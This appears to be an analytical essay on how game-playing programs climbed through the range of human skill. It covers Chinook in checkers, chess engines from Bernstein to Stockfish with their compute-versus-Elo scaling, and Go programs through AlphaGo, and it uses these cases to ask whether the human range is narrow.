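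These figures give a rough estimate of the rating gap between Tinsley and perfect play. Suppose that a perfect program wins a share p of its games against the champion and draws the others. Its expected score is (1 + p)/2, and by the Elo formula the gap is

400 × log₁₀((1 + p)/(1 − p)).

If p is 5 percent, the gap is 17 points. Chinook in 1992 was far from perfect, so a perfect program would probably have won a larger share, but even winning one game in five would put it only 70 points ahead. When Tinsley defended his title against Paul Davis in 1989, he won nine games and drew 23, which implies a gap of about 100 points. By this measure, the gap between Tinsley and perfect play was smaller than the gap between Davis and Tinsley. Draws also narrow the rating gaps between the strongest chess engines, and trained Hex programs stop gaining rating points once they play perfectly.

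A gap this small takes many games to measure. A program that wins one game in twenty and never loses needs about 100 games to collect five wins. Five wins without a loss is the fewest that would make luck an unlikely explanation, because an evenly matched program would have only 1 chance in 32 of winning all five decisive games.

The limit is not quite absolute. Some drawn positions are harder to defend than others, so two perfect players can have different results against people. Early versions of Chinook treated all draws alike. Later the team had it score them from slightly worse than even to a third of a piece better than even, depending on how easily an opponent might go wrong. In a test match against Oldbury in April 1994, Chinook won three games and drew nine. In all three wins, it had already calculated that the position was a draw.

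### What the last improvements cost

If the final stretch was hard because the champion played almost perfectly, large improvements to the program should have barely changed its results. Schaeffer's account of the two years before the 1992 match fits this well. The team did a great deal of work after the 1990 US Open with no visible gain. A version with revised checkers knowledge then scored 53.5 percent against its predecessor, a difference of about 24 Elo points, which Schaeffer did not consider significant.

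Deeper search also improved play less and less. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993), in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, argued that checkers programs were close to the point where looking further ahead was no longer worth the extra computation. The checkers programmer Fierz (2003), in *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, objected that the team's test matches were too short to show this, but he got the same result from much longer ones. He attributed it to the databases, which leave a program only the first 10 to 20 moves of a game in which to go wrong. Looking further ahead shortens that stretch again, so each improvement has fewer mistakes left to prevent.

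But Schaeffer's account also shows that many of Chinook's problems were ordinary faults in the program. Two losses just before the 1992 match exposed an old error in how it judged positions where one side was a piece down. He thought the match would have been one-sided if the team hadn't found that error. During the match the team found another fault that could slow the search threefold, and Chinook misjudged pieces that a king could attack from behind. Faults like these could survive for years because weaker opponents seldom exploited them. To compete with a player who lost perhaps one game in twenty, Chinook had to make serious errors about as rarely, and finding those errors took strong opponents and a lot of checking by hand.

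For the 1994 match the team had 16 processors instead of eight, each about five times as fast as the old ones. This tenfold increase in computing power let Chinook search only about two moves deeper. The team also enlarged the opening book twelvefold, extended the databases and removed many errors from the evaluation formula. Chinook lost seven of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, and one of 196 in 1994 and 1995.

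Chinook reached second place in the US Open in its second year, then took about four more years to match Tinsley. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because Schaeffer already had ten years of experience with chess programs when the first stage began. In the later years, the team kept the same four components and spent its time on faster hardware, larger databases and the search for rare mistakes, with no change of method comparable to the arrival of neural networks in Go.

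## Chess: a steady climb through the human range

Researchers neglected checkers for most of the years between Samuel's program and Chinook, but they never stopped working on chess. The dates of chess milestones are therefore better evidence of how hard each stage of progress was. Chess also has far more measurements, including several that separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs.

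### From Bernstein's program to Deep Blue

Around 1950 Alan Turing devised a procedure for playing chess that no computer of the time could run. According to Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, he had to carry it out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes per move to look only two moves ahead. By 1957 Alex Bernstein's program could play a full game on an IBM 704 mainframe. AI Impacts puts that program at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, so programs reached beginner level as soon as they could play at all. The 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

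Ten years after Bernstein's program, Mac Hack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it lost four games and drew one. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* rates it above all earlier programs and most casual players. Prost's *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives its rating as about 1500, the level of an average club player. Mac Hack also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had said that a ten-year-old could beat the machine.

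David Levy, a Scottish International Master (the title below grandmaster), bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He later wrote that no program had been good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until 1977, but that the success of Chess 4.5 changed his mind. Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7. In 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought, a machine that had beaten the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament the year before. Deep Thought's developers moved to IBM and built Deep Blue.

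Programs caught up with the best players sooner in fast games, where people have less time to avoid mistakes. Prost reports that Kasparov played five-minute games against the program Fritz 2 in 1992 and won six, drew one and lost four. Deep Blue first beat Kasparov in a game at normal tournament speed in 1996, but Kasparov won that match 4–2. Deep Blue won a match against him in May 1997. Thompson and colleagues give 1996 as the year Deep Blue beat the champion, which is true only of the single game.

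To measure the final stretch, we also need a date for strong amateur play, which is about 2000 Elo. Prost describes the growth of the best engines' ratings as strikingly linear, from Mac Hack's 1500 in the mid-1960s to an estimated 3200 for Deep Rybka 3 in 2011. A straight line between these points rises 37 points a year and passes 2000 in about 1979. This fits with Levy's decision in 1977 to take programs seriously, so the table uses 1978.

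| Stretch | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First complete program to beginner level | 1957 | about 0 |
| Beginner level to strong amateur | 1957 to about 1978 | about 21 |
| Strong amateur to first grandmasters beaten | about 1978 to 1988 | about 10 |
| First grandmasters beaten to match win over the champion | 1988 to 1997 | 9 |
| Match win over the champion to highest rating above any human's | 1997 to 2006 | 9 |

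The final stretch took about 19 years if it ended with Deep Blue's match win in 1997, or 28 years if it ended in 2006. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls that match the point at which chess programs became superhuman, but AI Impacts prefers 2006 in its later page on the human range. Rybka 1.2, the engine that passed Kasparov's rating in 2006, was rated 2902, which is also above the 2882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. AI Impacts adds that the human record would probably be lower without engines, because top players learn from them.

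These dates count heavily against the claim that the human range is narrow, since programs reached beginner level almost immediately and then took about half a century to pass the champion. They also count against the same claim about trained players alone, because programs took roughly as long to climb from strong amateur to champion as they had taken to reach strong amateur level. It is less certain whether the climb slowed near the top. If programs started at a rating of 800 in 1957, they gained about 57 points a year up to 2000 and 32 a year from then until Rybka reached 2902 in 2006. If they started at 1000 in 1950, the rate up to 2000 falls to 36, and most of the difference disappears.

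### What each step cost in compute

Thompson and colleagues estimated how much compute chess programs needed for each gain in rating. They collected records of programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Up to 2006, they took playing strength from games against people. After that they used games between engines at the World Computer Chess Championship, because people were no longer strong enough to test the best engines. Their measure of compute was the number of positions a program examined per second. They then fitted a straight line to 31 programs for which they had both figures:

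Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second).

In chess, a tenfold increase in speed goes with 242 more rating points, or about 73 points per doubling. The figure for Go is almost the same, at 246 points per tenfold increase. On average, the ratings of chess programs rose 37.6 points a year and their speed rose 38 percent a year. The Deep Blue team had made a similar estimate when planning the hardware to beat Kasparov, expecting 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

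By this formula, a program that plays like a strong amateur, rated 2000, must become about 4,400 times as fast to gain the 882 points that separate it from the highest human rating (882/242 is about 3.64, and 10^3.64 is about 4,400). That is a smaller multiple of compute than the 1,200 points from beginner to strong amateur require, which is about 91,000. At a growth rate of 38 percent a year, the final stretch takes 26 years, close to the 28 years in the table.

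The last steps take by far the most compute. The table below gives compute as a multiple of what a 2000-rated program uses. Its ratings start at the human record and go down in steps of 242 points, with a shorter step at the bottom.

| Rating | Compute | Share of the final total added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | – |
| 2156 | 4.4 | 0.1 percent |
| 2398 | 44 | 0.9 percent |
| 2640 | 441 | 9 percent |
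| 2882 | 4,412 | 90 percent |

Each full step of 242 points multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, and the last step accounts for nine tenths of all the compute the final program uses. Reaching strong amateur level takes about 1/4,400 of that total. A team with a fixed computer would find the last 242 points almost impossible to gain, but a team that could wait for hardware to improve would have to wait no longer for them than for the previous 242.

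The last steps were expensive mainly for the team that took them first. IBM paid for a supercomputer instead of waiting for computing power to get cheaper. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked when IBM's Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1996 and 1997, and has fallen since. They estimate that under Moore's law, the computing power available for a given price grows about 48 percent a year over the long run. At that rate, a budget that buys enough compute for strong amateur play buys 4,400 times as much after about 21 years.

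The factor of 4,400 is rough. The statistical uncertainty in the slope alone allows anything from about 1,700 to 16,000, and the Deep Blue team's figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed gives about 26,000. Individual programs typically fall about 180 points above or below the line. For Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, the formula gives a rating of almost 3,090, and about 21 million positions a second should have been enough to reach Kasparov's level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov only narrowly, so its real strength was probably more than 200 points below the formula's rating.

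### Faster computers or better programs

According to Thompson and colleagues, differences in compute explain 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings, and everything else, including better algorithms, explains only 12 percent. The 88 percent measures how closely the ratings follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of speed, not how much of the progress faster computers caused. The same paper plots speed against the calendar year, and a straight line again explains 88 percent of the variation. Compute grew so regularly that anything else that improved steadily over those decades would match the ratings about as well. Programmers' methods for skipping useless moves are an obvious candidate.

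The paper defends a causal reading on the grounds that engineers have run experiments in which the same system does better with more compute, and that companies would not have spent so much on hardware that brought no benefit. Both are good evidence that compute helps, but they don't show how much of the total gain it produced. The paper's conclusion partly acknowledges this, since it credits computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of compute, because it understates the compute used by programs that do more work on each position, as AlphaZero does.

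Running a new chess program at the speed of an old computer helps separate the effect of better software from that of faster hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) did this with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines that did not use neural networks. Hippke had it play slower versions of itself and older engines, then matched its speed in those games to the speeds of old processors. Stockfish's rating fell to about 2850, Kasparov's level, at the speed of a 486 processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips to reach that level in 1997. Hippke estimates that the better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

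By this estimate, the final step to the championship required a supercomputer in 1997 only because programmers had not yet found better methods. The test may slightly overstate the new program's strength on old hardware, because Hippke left its memory at the modern size, which a 1994 computer would not have had. Modern engines also contain knowledge that their developers gained by running enormous numbers of games on fast computers, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from the computing power used to develop it.

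*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke's follow-up, tested the reverse case. He first tried Rebel 6, a descendant of the program that won the 1992 world computer championship, but it lost all 1,000 games to the current Stockfish, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became eight times as fast over that period, but the old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one.

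Running the old version with eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50 percent of the 379-point gap between the two versions on a public rating list, and 30 percent of the 631 points that Stockfish's developers measured by playing versions against each other. The earlier estimate that compute contributed 30 to 50 percent comes from these two figures. Games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the true share is probably closer to 50 percent.

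Hippke ran the second test because of a question from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. Running a new engine on an old computer shows only the first kind of software improvement, because the old engine is playing on the machine it was designed for. On a new computer, the old engine is at a disadvantage both because its software is worse and because it is less suited to the bigger machine. Christiano gave the example of a new engine that needs only 1 percent of the old hardware to beat the old engine, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete.

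Hippke's results point in that direction. Running the new engine on old hardware showed a software gain of 100- to 1,000-fold over roughly two decades. Running the old engine on new hardware showed a 32-fold gain in eight years, which would compound to almost 6,000-fold over twenty. The comparison is rough because the two tests cover different periods and engines. Hippke also found that modern software has a smaller advantage on the slowest machines, because no program can do much with so little compute, so better methods seem to have mattered more at high skill levels than at low ones.

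In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) compared gains from better algorithms with gains from hardware in areas including chess. The algorithmic gains were about 50 to 100 percent as large as the hardware gains, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 12 percent for everything besides compute therefore looks much too low as a share of progress. Most of the improvements were small, and together they formed a fairly smooth curve. This matches the record in chess, where no single idea before 2006 produced a leap from amateur to champion.

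If half of the gain came from better programs, the figure of 4,400 times the compute applies only while researchers keep improving the software. In a reply to Christiano, Hippke wrote that a doubling of compute is worth about 300 points to an engine running at very low speed, but only about 30 points after ten more doublings. At 30 points per doubling, a gain of 242 points takes about 270 times the compute instead of ten times. Ratings kept rising steadily over the decades partly because new programs replaced old ones before the old ones stopped gaining much from extra speed.

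### Whether each extra ply brought less

Long before these tests, programmers had asked whether each extra ply of search (one move by one side) would add less strength as programs improved. If so, the last steps to the championship would be harder than the earlier ones even if computers kept getting faster. In 1982 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had his champion program Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper. At depths from 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points, with no sign of a decline.

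The Belle result fits later estimates of how much extra compute raises ratings. Prost gives a rounder figure of 200 points per ply and uses it to explain that ratings rose in a straight line because each ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor and computer speed also grew by a roughly constant factor every few years. If each extra ply takes six times the compute, 200 points per ply equals 257 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 242 that Thompson, Ge and Manso found.

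But each match in the experiment had only 20 games, as Heinz (2000) points out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*. If the deeper version scores 75 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is plus or minus 19 percentage points. Its true score could then be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, which is an Elo gain of about 40 to 480 points. An experiment this small could not have detected even a large decline in the gain from deeper search.

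Later experiments also had too few games. Between 1983 and 1997, programmers tested Belle again, along with Hitech, Phoenix and The Turk, and found average gains of 195 to 228 points per ply. Most of these matches had 16 to 20 games, though The Turk's had 80. The advantage of The Turk's deeper version even seemed to grow after 6 plies. Heinz reanalysed all these results and found that none measured the gain reliably. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

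Other researchers thought that the gains from extra search depth in chess were declining but that something was hiding the decline. In checkers and Othello, extra depth clearly brought less and less. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, called the apparently constant gains in chess misleading and attributed them to properties of chess and of chess programs. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that programs searching up to 9 plies still made so many errors that an opponent searching deeper always had plenty to exploit. Heinz agreed that a decline was likely but doubted that their evidence would pass a rigorous statistical test.

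He then ran a large enough experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs on sale at the time. It played 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less deeply. He also ran 2,500 games between identical copies to check that the opening positions were fair. The last column of the table is calculated from his results and leaves out draws.

| Depths compared (plies) | Deeper version wins | Draws | Deeper version loses | Elo gain | Deeper version's share of decisive games |
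|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 | 81% |
| 8 and 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 | 81% |
| 10 and 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 | 80% |
| 12 and 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 | 75% |

The gain from each extra ply fell by almost half. The decline was statistically significant, but Heinz could not say exactly how steep it was, and he had tested only one program. Much of the decline came from an increase in draws. Even if the deeper version had kept winning 81 percent of the decisive games, the additional draws would have cut its advantage from 159 points to about 105. In decisive games, an extra ply helped nearly as much at depth 10 as at depth 6.

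Another kind of experiment measures, without playing games, how often a program changes its chosen move when it searches one ply deeper. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn tested the program Crafty this way on 347 positions. Between 9 and 14 plies, each extra ply changed its choice about 15 to 17 percent of the time, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15 percent in his own program up to 16 plies. The new move is not necessarily much better than the old one, so these results are compatible with rating gains that shrink as search deepens.

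Guid and Bratko later ran such experiments with three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. They found that the decline depended on how much the position favoured one side and on how well the program evaluated positions. The value of another ply therefore varies with the program, as the value of another doubling does.

### Above the best humans

Chess programs kept improving at least as fast after they passed the world champion. On the Swedish list, the top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or 47 points a year, compared with an average of 37.6 over the history of chess programs. Thompson and colleagues put the best engine in July 2021 at 3547, 665 points above Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, a player with Carlsen's peak rating would score about 2 percent of the points against it. The exact gap is uncertain, since Stockfish was rated 3745 that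 year on a list based on faster games.

Further gains are getting harder to see because strong engines draw so often. The Chessprogramming wiki gives a draw rate of 31.0 percent on one rating list when each engine has four minutes for 40 moves, and 37.2 percent when each has 40 minutes. In a forum thread called *Doubling of time control* (2016), a participant extended a fitted curve for the engine Komodo and guessed that, at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, doubling its thinking time would gain it nothing and all its games against itself would be draws.

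Draws narrow the rating gaps between top chess players, as they did in checkers. The chess website Lichess reported in 2025 that Stockfish had beaten Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on a neural network, by 57.5 to 42.5 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a score that corresponds to about 53 Elo points. Engines of quite different ability can be separated by a gap this small, so a small gap does not prove that little is left to learn.

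Handicap games can reveal differences in strength that don't show in games on equal terms. In chess, the stronger side gives "odds" by starting without one of its pieces. Versions of Leela that play at odds have been available on Lichess since about 2023. An extra knight is far more than a strong player should need to win against correct defence, so Leela can win at knight odds only if its opponent makes mistakes. The results are therefore evidence of how far people are from perfect play, as well as from the engine's level.

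Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, has played three handicap matches against Leela, which started each game without one of its pieces. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, the fastest common form of the game. In blitz, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, he lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. The larger handicap helped him less than he had expected. His scores imply that he was about 340 rating points weaker than Leela at knight odds and 130 points weaker at rook odds. But the hardware had improved between the matches, so the difference understates the effect of the larger handicap.

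Nakamura's 12.5 percent at knight odds was a good result. Kaufman reports in a post in Guier (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. People do much better with more time. An unnamed grandmaster from Israel scored 4.5 out of 10 at knight odds with 20 minutes per game plus five seconds a move, according to the announcement *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*. At that point, nobody had an even score against the program at any speed.

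The odds versions kept improving. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reported that they were beating grandmasters by large margins at rook odds in rapid games. In blitz, a person needed to be close to International Master level just to break even against the engine playing without its queen. Fast games exaggerate the engine's advantage because it can examine many positions in a few seconds. The rapid games are better evidence that the gap is large, because the players had time to think and still lost despite having an extra rook.

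### Whether Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to the median player

Some people in the debate about the human range argue that Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to the median chess player. If so, the human range covers most of the possible range of skill in chess, which would count against the view that there is a vast range above the best humans. They have a good case if skill is measured in rating points. The best engine in 2021 was rated about 665 points above Carlsen's peak, while that peak was almost 1,400 points above an average club player rated 1500, and further above people who rarely play.

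Draws limit how far above the engine a perfect player could be rated. Regan assumes that an engine could draw half its games against any opponent. If so, a perfect player would be at most about 190 points above the engine and 855 points above Carlsen's peak. That gap is still much smaller than Carlsen's lead over the club player. The assumption is plausible for today's engines, but it can't be tested directly without a perfect player.

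The argument is much weaker if distance is measured by the work needed to cross it. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 242 rating points, the 665 points from Carlsen to the engine take about 560 times the compute, while the climb from the average club player to Carlsen takes about 500,000 times. But this rate can't be extended to perfect play, because rating gains shrink as draws become more common. The only certain way to play perfectly is to know the result of every position that matters, and tables of solved chess positions are complete only up to seven pieces. Checkers, a far smaller game, was solved thirteen years after Chinook won its title.

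The odds matches also make top players look further from perfect play than the ratings do. A perfect player would almost certainly win every game with an extra knight. In blitz, players from the world's top 50 could not win one game in 80 with that advantage against an engine. Carlsen may lose few rating points by not playing perfectly, because many of his mistakes don't change the result of an even game. But an engine that starts a piece down can win only by exploiting such mistakes again and again.

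## Go: years at amateur level, then past the champion in months

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Chess programs improved steadily because each faster computer let them look further ahead, but for years faster computers helped Go programs little. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) gives the usual estimate of 250 possible moves per turn in Go, against 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering 3.9 billion positions instead of 1.5 million.

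Judging the positions at the end of the search was an even bigger problem. A chess program can start by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a group's value depends on whether it will survive, which may depend on stones on the other side of the board.

### From hand-written rules to random games

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Grace thinks programs were better than human beginners by 1987. But programs rarely entered human tournaments, so their early ranks are guesses by people such as David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading programs.

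For the next twenty years, programmers mostly wrote Go knowledge into their programs by hand. Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025) describes the best-known example, GnuGo, which had separate modules for invasions, capturing races, the opening and the endgame. Its developers set the many bonuses and penalties in these modules by hand. GnuGo often concentrated on a local fight when another part of the board mattered more, and it wasted moves protecting groups that were almost certainly safe. It was stronger than only about a quarter of casual players. The essay suggests that the approach lasted so long partly because people had built careers on it.

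Handicap games show how slowly these programs improved. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, converts the results of public games into amateur ranks. It treats a 9 dan professional as a 9 dan amateur and counts a handicap of n stones as n − ½ stones. It subtracts the half stone because Black also moves first in an even game, so the first handicap stone only spares Black the compensation points White normally gets.

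At the end of 1997, Handtalk, then the leading program, was given an 11-stone head start against three Taiwanese trainee professionals and won two of the games. If the trainees were as strong as 6 dan amateurs, Handtalk was about 6 kyu. The eleven-year-old in Scott Alexander's example appears to have been one of the trainees, and would have beaten nearly all adult players.

From about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors barely helped Go programs. What changed this was Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a position is by playing random games from it. The program builds a tree of the moves it has tried and repeats four steps:

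1. Start from the current position and follow the tree downwards. At each position, choose the move with the highest value of w/n + c × √(ln N / n), where n is how often the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries led to a win, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. From there, play random moves for both sides until the game ends, and see who won. This is called a playout.
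4. Go back up the path and update the counts of tries and wins at every position along it.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The first term of the formula favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few tries. Suppose move A has won 60 of 100 tries and move B has won 5 of 10. With c = 1, A gets 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B gets 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its value falls and the program returns to A.

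This method needs no formula for judging an unfinished position, because it plays games to the end, where the score is easy to count. It can also use whatever computing power is available, since many processors can run playouts at once. Purely random games are a poor guide to who is winning, so programmers steered the playouts towards sensible moves. The programs still had trouble in sharp fights, where random play seldom finds the one precise sequence that matters.

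The table applies computer-go.info's conversion to some of the best-known games. A win only sets a rough lower limit on the program's rank, and most of these results come from single games.

| Date | Program and opponent | Handicap | Rank implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | Handtalk won two of three against trainees | 11 stones | about 6 kyu |
| August 2008 | MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, 8 dan professional | 9 stones | about 1 kyu |
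| March 2012 | Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone beat Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone beat Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan professional | 4 stones | 5 to 6 dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 9 dan professional | none | above 9 dan |

Programs gained about five ranks in the eleven years before MoGo's win and another five or six in the next three and a half years. Zen had already reached 5 dan on an internet Go server in 2011, which is consistent with its result against Takemiya. The gains then stopped for two years. Takemiya and Ishida were in their sixties when they played, so the programs may have been slightly weaker than the table suggests.

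### What AlphaGo added

By 2015 several groups were training neural networks to predict the moves of strong human players. Some of these networks could beat most casual players without searching. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built with a team of 15 to 20 people, combined two kinds of network with Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind trained a policy network on games from an internet Go server to estimate how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move. A value network learned from games AlphaGo played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position.

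In the search, AlphaGo chose moves by a formula of the form

average value + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N and n count tries as before. A move that looks pointless to the network gets hardly any attention, so the search can ignore most of the 250 possibilities. At a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, so it no longer depended on playouts alone.

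DeepMind published ratings for four versions of the program. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

| Version | Main result | Hardware during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, early 2017 | 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
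| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

These ratings come mostly from games between programs, which tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the gaps between versions are probably smaller against people.

AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, which implies a lead of about 240 Elo points. Fan Hui's two wins came in five informal games with less time per move, according to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016). These results did not settle how AlphaGo would do against the best players. In January 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told Conn that the world champion was considerably stronger than Fan Hui, though he wouldn't predict with confidence that people would stay ahead for much longer.

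Lee Sedol lost the first three games of his five-game match against AlphaGo and won the fourth. Modern Descartes attributes AlphaGo's loss in that game to a flaw in its search. The program could not carry an analysis from one line of play to another, so in a complicated fight it had to keep repeating the same work. Five games are too few to show that AlphaGo was the stronger player overall. Better evidence came around New Year 2017, when AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its fast online games against professionals. A program with a 95 percent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than one time in twenty.

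The hardware column shows a decrease, contrary to the usual pattern in chess. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie with a twelfth as many TPUs as its predecessor had used against Lee, although the newer chips were faster. DeepMind had improved the networks in the months between the matches, so the program needed less search to find a good move.

### Self-play without human games

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and knew only the rules. It used one network both to suggest moves and to predict the winner, and it used no playouts. As it played against itself, each search chose a better move than the network would have alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next searches better, which gave it better examples to learn from. Modern Descartes points out that before AlphaGo Zero automated this cycle, DeepMind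 had gone through it by hand, first for AlphaGo and several more times for AlphaGo Master.

DeepMind's 2017 paper describes one training run in enough detail to roughly time its stages. After 3 hours the program played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It therefore reached beginner level in about a twelfth of the time it needed to pass the champion. This is evidence against a narrow human range, in which case beginner level should have come late in the run and champion level soon afterwards. The researchers judged the beginner stage by how the games looked, but they would have to be wrong by many hours to reverse this conclusion.

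The same paper tests whether imitation slows programs near human level. DeepMind trained a network of the same design on games from an internet Go server between strong human players, mostly amateurs. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Networks trained on human games also tend to play somewhat worse than the people they learn from. Imitation held the networks back, but the original AlphaGo still passed the champion because search compensated for its network's weakness.

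### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

Alexander's summary stresses that within six months programs went from never having beaten a professional on even terms to beating Lee Sedol. His critics reply that he left out 2011 to 2015. Players were already using Zen as a training partner in those years, and by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing for professional qualification. AlphaGo also did not go from nothing to far above everyone in those six months. Lee said after the Fan Hui match that he could beat it, and he was probably right about the version that played in October.

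The dates support the critics if the whole climb is the yardstick.

| Stretch | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First program to beginner level | 1968 to before 1987 | under 19 |
| Beginner level to strong amateur | before 1987 to 2011 | over 24 |
| Strong amateur to first professional beaten on even terms | 2011 to October 2015 | about 4 |
| First professional beaten to match win over Lee Sedol | October 2015 to March 2016 | under half a year |
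| Match win over Lee Sedol to clearly superhuman play | March 2016 to 2017 | about 1 |

Programs took about five years to get from 5 dan to the win over Lee, roughly a sixth of the total time from beginner level. This stretch covers between a ninth and a sixth of the distance in handicap stones, depending on how weak a beginner is, so by that measure programs improved at about their average speed for the whole range. Measured in steps of equal win rate, it covers a third of the distance, so they improved about twice as fast as average.

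Go fits the claim that trained players span a narrow range of skill much better than chess does, because chess programs took about as long to go from strong play to world-champion play as they had taken to become strong. One commenter guessed that trained Go players span about ten stones. If so, Go programs crossed that range in only about eight years, from MoGo's win in 2008 to AlphaGo's in 2016.

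But Alexander is right that progress within the final stretch was very uneven. Programs needed a four-stone handicap against 9 dan professionals in 2012 and still played them with four stones in 2014, but by 2016 they needed none. In 2014, nobody could have predicted the date of the last step from the recent trend.

Fortune (2016) and others reported that experts had expected to wait at least another decade, but Brundage thinks this was never a consensus. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected a long wait. But about a year before AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui became public, Michael Bowling, another researcher on game-playing programs, predicted superhuman Go within five years. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was a year too early. He was partly lucky, because the trend slowed soon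 after his forecast and then sped up again.

### How much hardware and effort explain

Brundage mainly argues that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs came from a mix of better methods, far more computing power and a larger team. The biggest version in DeepMind's tests used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while he could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. Rival programs with neural networks were also improving before most people had heard of AlphaGo. Darkforest, built by two people at Facebook, rose two or three ranks within a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen was briefly ranked 7 dan in January 2016.

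Brundage also draws on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different hardware, with two seconds per move. On the weakest machine it was rated about 2200, only a little above Zen and Crazy Stone, and on the largest cluster well over 3000. Hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional level, which Brundage suggests may mean that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range.

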